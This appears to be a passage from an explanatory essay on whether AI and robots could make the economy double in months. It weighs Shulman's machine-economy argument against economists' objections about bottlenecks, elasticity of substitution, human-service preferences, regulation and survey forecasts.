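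The number of robots could double more times than energy use, because so few robots exist now. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of sunlight could run 10^14 humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as manufacturers had made by 2025, which is 30 doublings. They extend their learning curves across the whole increase to check whether robots could reach biological speeds before energy ran out. The doubling time falls to a few days in their cautious case, a few hours in their middle case, and less than a second in their most optimistic case. The last result suggests that the method is unreliable over such a long range.

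Shulman expects industry to move into space as it approaches the limits on Earth. He estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to lose heat as Earth does, which would allow another 31 doublings. At three months each, they would take less than eight years. Distance would probably slow this growth, since a trip to the asteroid belt with today's rockets usually takes more than a year. Computing would be especially easy to move, because a data centre in orbit can send a drug design back to Earth without shipping anything.

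A short lead could matter because most of these resources have no owner. Shulman gives the example of a state whose machines double 12 times before its rivals can start. The rivals eventually get the same technology, but by then the leader's robots may already occupy the Moon and the asteroids in numbers far too large to dislodge. International waters and Antarctica could offer similar opportunities on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory in space, but Shulman questions whether it would stop industry from expanding there.

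The size of this advantage depends heavily on the doubling time. Twelve doublings in a year would require Shulman's speculative one-month doubling time for solar energy. At one doubling a year, the leader would only be twice as large when its rivals began. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill say even that might be enough for military dominance, since having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological advantage.

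## Economists' objections: bottlenecks, human preferences and regulation

Earth has enough sunlight for about ten more doublings of energy use. Many economists doubt that growth would approach that limit quickly, because they expect it to slow wherever production still depends on people. Production could still depend on people because machines can't do certain jobs, customers want a human, or the law requires one.

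### The Baumol effect

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin used farming to explain how the Baumol effect, the growing weight of slowly improving sectors, can hold back the whole economy. In 1800 people spent most of their income on food. Farms then became so productive that food is now a small part of the economy, and further improvements in farming add little to overall growth. Healthcare and education improved much more slowly and now take a larger share. If AI automated most of the economy, the work left to people could likewise take up a growing share and limit overall growth.

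The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one good can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, no amount of one good can fully replace another.

Suppose a share h of today's economy has to stay human. Let H be the output of that part and M the output of the automated part, both as multiples of today's levels. A standard formula for total output, Y, is:

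Y = [h · H^(−k) + (1 − h) · M^(−k)]^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

As M grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero. If human output stays at today's level, so that H is 1, total output can rise at most to:

Y = h^(−σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5 and h at 10%, output can rise to at most ten times today's level. The arithmetic is the same as for a ten-hour job in which one hour can't be shortened: even if the other nine hours took no time, the job would go only ten times faster.

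The ceiling is higher if people who lose their jobs to machines move into the human-only work. If that work employs a share h of workers today and the newcomers are equally productive, its output can rise by a factor of 1/h. The table shows both cases.

| σ | 10% stays human, no one moves | 10% stays human, everyone moves | 1% stays human, no one moves | 1% stays human, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
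| 0.2 | 1.8-fold | 18-fold | 3.2-fold | 316-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold | 7.2-fold | 720-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

These are limits on the size of the economy, not on how fast it grows. A tenfold rise would count as explosive growth if it took less than about nine years, because growth would then average more than 30% a year. But an economy doubling every three months would reach the same ceiling in ten months. Retraining most of the workforce would probably take longer than that, so the lower ceilings matter more for Shulman's claim than for the 30% threshold.

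### The case for slow acceleration

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, models in detail how human work could hold growth back. In the model, the economy needs a fixed set of tasks, and firms give each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, which makes it hard to replace one task with another, so the scarcest tasks, which they call "weak links", limit total output. If machines could do unlimited amounts of a third of the economy's work, which is roughly all cognitive work, GDP in the model would rise by less than 20%.

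Jones and Tonetti base the model on American history since 1950. They estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would have been lost. Growth came mainly from giving machines new tasks, because weak links soon limited the gains from making machines better at their old ones.

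Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge when machines took them over. The results are sensitive to its answers. If automation was half as fast as those answers imply, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If machines keep improving as fast as they have in private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. With such tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at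 0.5% a year.

Jones and Tonetti's model has no natural resource limits, so income can become infinite, which could not happen in a real economy. Once machines do every task in the model, output depends only on the stock of machines and their productivity, as in Shulman's machine economy. Jones and Tonetti therefore largely agree with Shulman, but they disagree with him about how long it takes to automate the last tasks.

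Jones and Tonetti's projections may be too slow for a world with human-level AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that their model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and that the researchers in the model don't concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards would be greatest. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them. Jones and Tonetti also fix investment at 20% of output, while Shulman expects returns high enough to attract far more. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation would come sooner than Jones assumes.

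### Where Shulman's reply works

Shulman thinks most versions of the Baumol objection depend on the assumption that AI can't do some human job. He told 80,000 Hours that several capable economists who had at first dismissed explosive growth turned out to be assuming this, and that some later changed their minds. He suspects that economists have spent so long correcting the public's fear of mass unemployment that they react the same way to AI that could do every job.

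Full substitution of AI for human labor answers some of these arguments well. For example, Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI could fully substitute for people, it could make those decisions too.

The reply doesn't rebut Jones and Tonetti's paper, which includes full automation and predicts explosive growth when it happens. It also doesn't establish when AI will be able to do the last few jobs, or address work that stays human for reasons other than ability.

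Shulman's second argument for those cases supposes that human-only work grows from 1% to 99% of the economy while everything else increases a thousandfold. He says people's total consumption must then have risen a hundredfold or more. The formula supports this if σ is 0.5, but if σ is 0.2 it does so only when people can move into the human-only work. If they can't, because the scarce good is something like time in front of the original *Mona Lisa*, total output rises just 3.2-fold. Shulman finds it absurd that people would care so little about having more of everything else, and he is probably right for most goods.

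Shulman also points out that the Baumol effect did not stop the Industrial Revolution from making people vastly richer. This is good evidence that economies can grow a lot despite bottlenecks. But that growth took about two centuries, so it is little help in judging whether an economy could double in months.

### Epoch AI's estimates

In their review for Epoch AI, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) try to quantify the arguments for and against 30% annual growth. They give three reasons to expect such growth if AI can broadly replace human labour.

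One is that investment could increase every major input, including the workers who do research. Using existing estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling the physical inputs raised output by at least 60%.

The number of AI workers could also grow quickly, even without new technology. If the computing hardware for one worker costs about $15,000, an economy that saves 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year. This estimate leaves out robots and depends on how much computing a human-level worker needs. If a worker needs ten times as much, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth unlikely at the hardware prices of the time.

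Finally, automation could cause a large one-off jump in output. They calculate that output would rise a hundredfold if σ were 0.5, 10% of tasks were left to people, and workers moved into those tasks. Growth would be explosive for part of the jump unless it took much longer than a decade.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. Among the more serious are regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, a long delay between automating the easiest and hardest tasks, and unreliable AI. They think explosive growth might well not happen if σ were about one third and AI were so unreliable that people had to supervise a quarter of all tasks.

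They reject most of the objections individually, but put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50% if AI can do most or all jobs. They warn against high confidence because the models have never been tested in such conditions. They also count growth as explosive if world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak in just one year, so the chance of output doubling in months would be much lower.

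Shulman cites the review as evidence that sceptics need implausible assumptions. He also gave feedback on it, so it is not fully independent support. Erdil and Besiroglu say that blocking a massive rise in output would require a σ below about one third, which they consider outside the standard range. Jones and Tonetti's main assumption is a σ of 0.3.

The evidence doesn't settle who is right. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution from studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the US economy. But when machines get cheaper, firms also automate more tasks, so these studies probably overstate how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 for their model and note that some estimates are above 1, where there would be no ceiling on output.

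Epoch AI later built a fuller simulation called GATE. Potlogea and Ho report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year at around 50 to 70% automation. When they made investors more cautious and stopped workers from changing tasks, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and became explosive near full automation.

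GATE's results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because its σ is about 0.6. At that value, unlimited automation of a third of the economy raises output about 1.9-fold in the ceiling formula, compared with 1.2-fold when σ is 0.3.

GATE's standard settings also give some very implausible results. They predict 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely, and imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Critics object that the model leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology and the robots needed for manual work. Others consider its forecasts too conservative because it omits rapid software feedback and general productivity improvements. GATE gives a reason to expect faster growth before full automation, but its timing is hard to trust, and without robots it can't be used to test how fast physical industry would double.

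### Services people want from people

Even if AI could do every job, customers might still prefer a person. Shulman disputes the claim that nobody would want a robot nanny. He argues that a mature robot nanny would be available day and night, know the child well, draw on experience with millions of other children and provide expert medical care in an emergency. Most parents who insisted on a human would then be choosing a much worse service.

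Shulman also argues that human service would be expensive. If incomes are fairly equal, paying for an hour of someone else's time takes about an hour of your own earnings, and few people would spend all day minding another family's child so that a human could mind theirs. He jokes that Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk could take turns as each other's waiters, but billionaires don't spend their fortunes that way.

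The cost argument is weaker if AI makes incomes very unequal, because owners of machines could then hire many people who had little to sell but their labor. Some services are also valuable mainly because a human provides them. Erdil and Besiroglu point to chess, where people still pay to watch human players although computers play far better. They guess that such preferences apply to 5 to 10% of today's tasks, and with σ at 0.7 they estimate that GDP could still rise at least a thousandfold.

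A preference for human service would also do little to slow the industries Shulman cares about most, because building solar panels and robots doesn't require human service. If people spent most of their money on each other's time, GDP could grow slowly while energy use and military production doubled quickly. Much of Shulman's argument about industrial and military power would still hold, but not the claim that the whole economy would double every few months.

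### Regulation and rivalry between states

Governments could require that humans do certain jobs or refuse to permit new factories and power plants. Shulman accepts that such rules can be costly. In New York and San Francisco, for instance, limits on building push housing prices to several times construction costs. But he argues that automated industry needs only a few places willing to host it. He thinks that if the United Arab Emirates could raise its income a hundredfold while the United States held back, it would do so, and its success would put pressure on other countries. Where the law required a human decision, managers could sign what their AI advisers wrote.

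Shulman thinks the restrictions many countries placed on nuclear power are a poor precedent for AI, because a country that kept its reactors got only somewhat cheaper electricity and could not supply the whole world. He considers nuclear weapons a better comparison, since the great powers all acquired them and other countries relied on allies that had them. Erdil and Besiroglu add that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out and the government eventually gave up.

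A small haven that depended on imports would be easier to stop. Shulman notes that Dutch industry leads in the machines used to make the most advanced chips, and that the United States and its partners already restrict chip exports. If the countries that control chip production agreed on limits, a haven with land and permits could still lack the computers to run its robots. Local bans might fail, as Shulman says, but joint controls could work as long as the supply chain stayed in a few countries.

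Shulman thinks the great powers might agree to slow down. Wiblin suggested that after a few doublings people would be much richer, have more to lose and want more safety. Shulman replied that even someone who favours fast growth might accept doubling every year instead of every month. At the highest speeds, he said, a leader serving a four- or five-year term would be like a British prime minister elected in 1800 who was still in charge today. But each country would fear that its rivals were going faster. Shulman has "reasonable hope" that the world would avoid the maximum speed, but doubts that governments would hold growth back drastically.

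An agreement to double only once a year would still allow explosive growth, but it would prevent the economy from doubling in months.

### When full automation comes, and what happens next

Someone can doubt Shulman's forecast because they think full substitution is far away or that its effects would be less dramatic. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey from March 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked about the two separately. They questioned economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the general public. The median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5% in every group, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%.

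*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also asked what would happen if progress were rapid, so that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks and did them as cheaply and reliably as humans do now. In that case, experts expected annual growth of around 4%, and economists expected 3.5%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Even at 7%, the economy would take about ten years to double.

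Economists question AI's economic effects as well as how soon capable AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about these effects, and less about the pace of AI progress. Economists explained their forecasts by citing slow adoption, ageing populations, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a rich country.

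The rapid scenario is not full substitution, because AI surpasses people at only "most" tasks and respondents were told that laws or social norms might delay its use. But if robots could do nearly all factory work faster than people by 2030, growth of only 3.5% two decades later, in 2050, would require very strong bottlenecks or strict regulation. The forecasts are a reason for caution, but they are judgements based partly on precedents from partial automation.

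Korinek and colleagues model the next few years, but they assign no probabilities to their scenarios and leave out rapid progress in robotics.

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of all tasks affected by AI | GDP compared with no AI | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 32.4% higher | 15.4% |

Even in the extreme scenario, the net return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%, far below the 100% that Shulman thinks could drive a rush of investment. Nearly 18% of workers from cognitive occupations are unemployed because they can't easily switch to other jobs. A software engineer, for example, might struggle to become an electrician. These results are for partial automation, so we can't tell from them what would happen once robots did the other jobs too.

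Korinek and colleagues also asked nearly 11,000 American adults what they expected AI to do and how widely people would use it, then entered their answers into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, about twice what the public predicted when Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly. The gap suggests that people may not have worked out what their own expectations about AI imply for growth, although the surveys took place months apart and the higher figure depends on the model.
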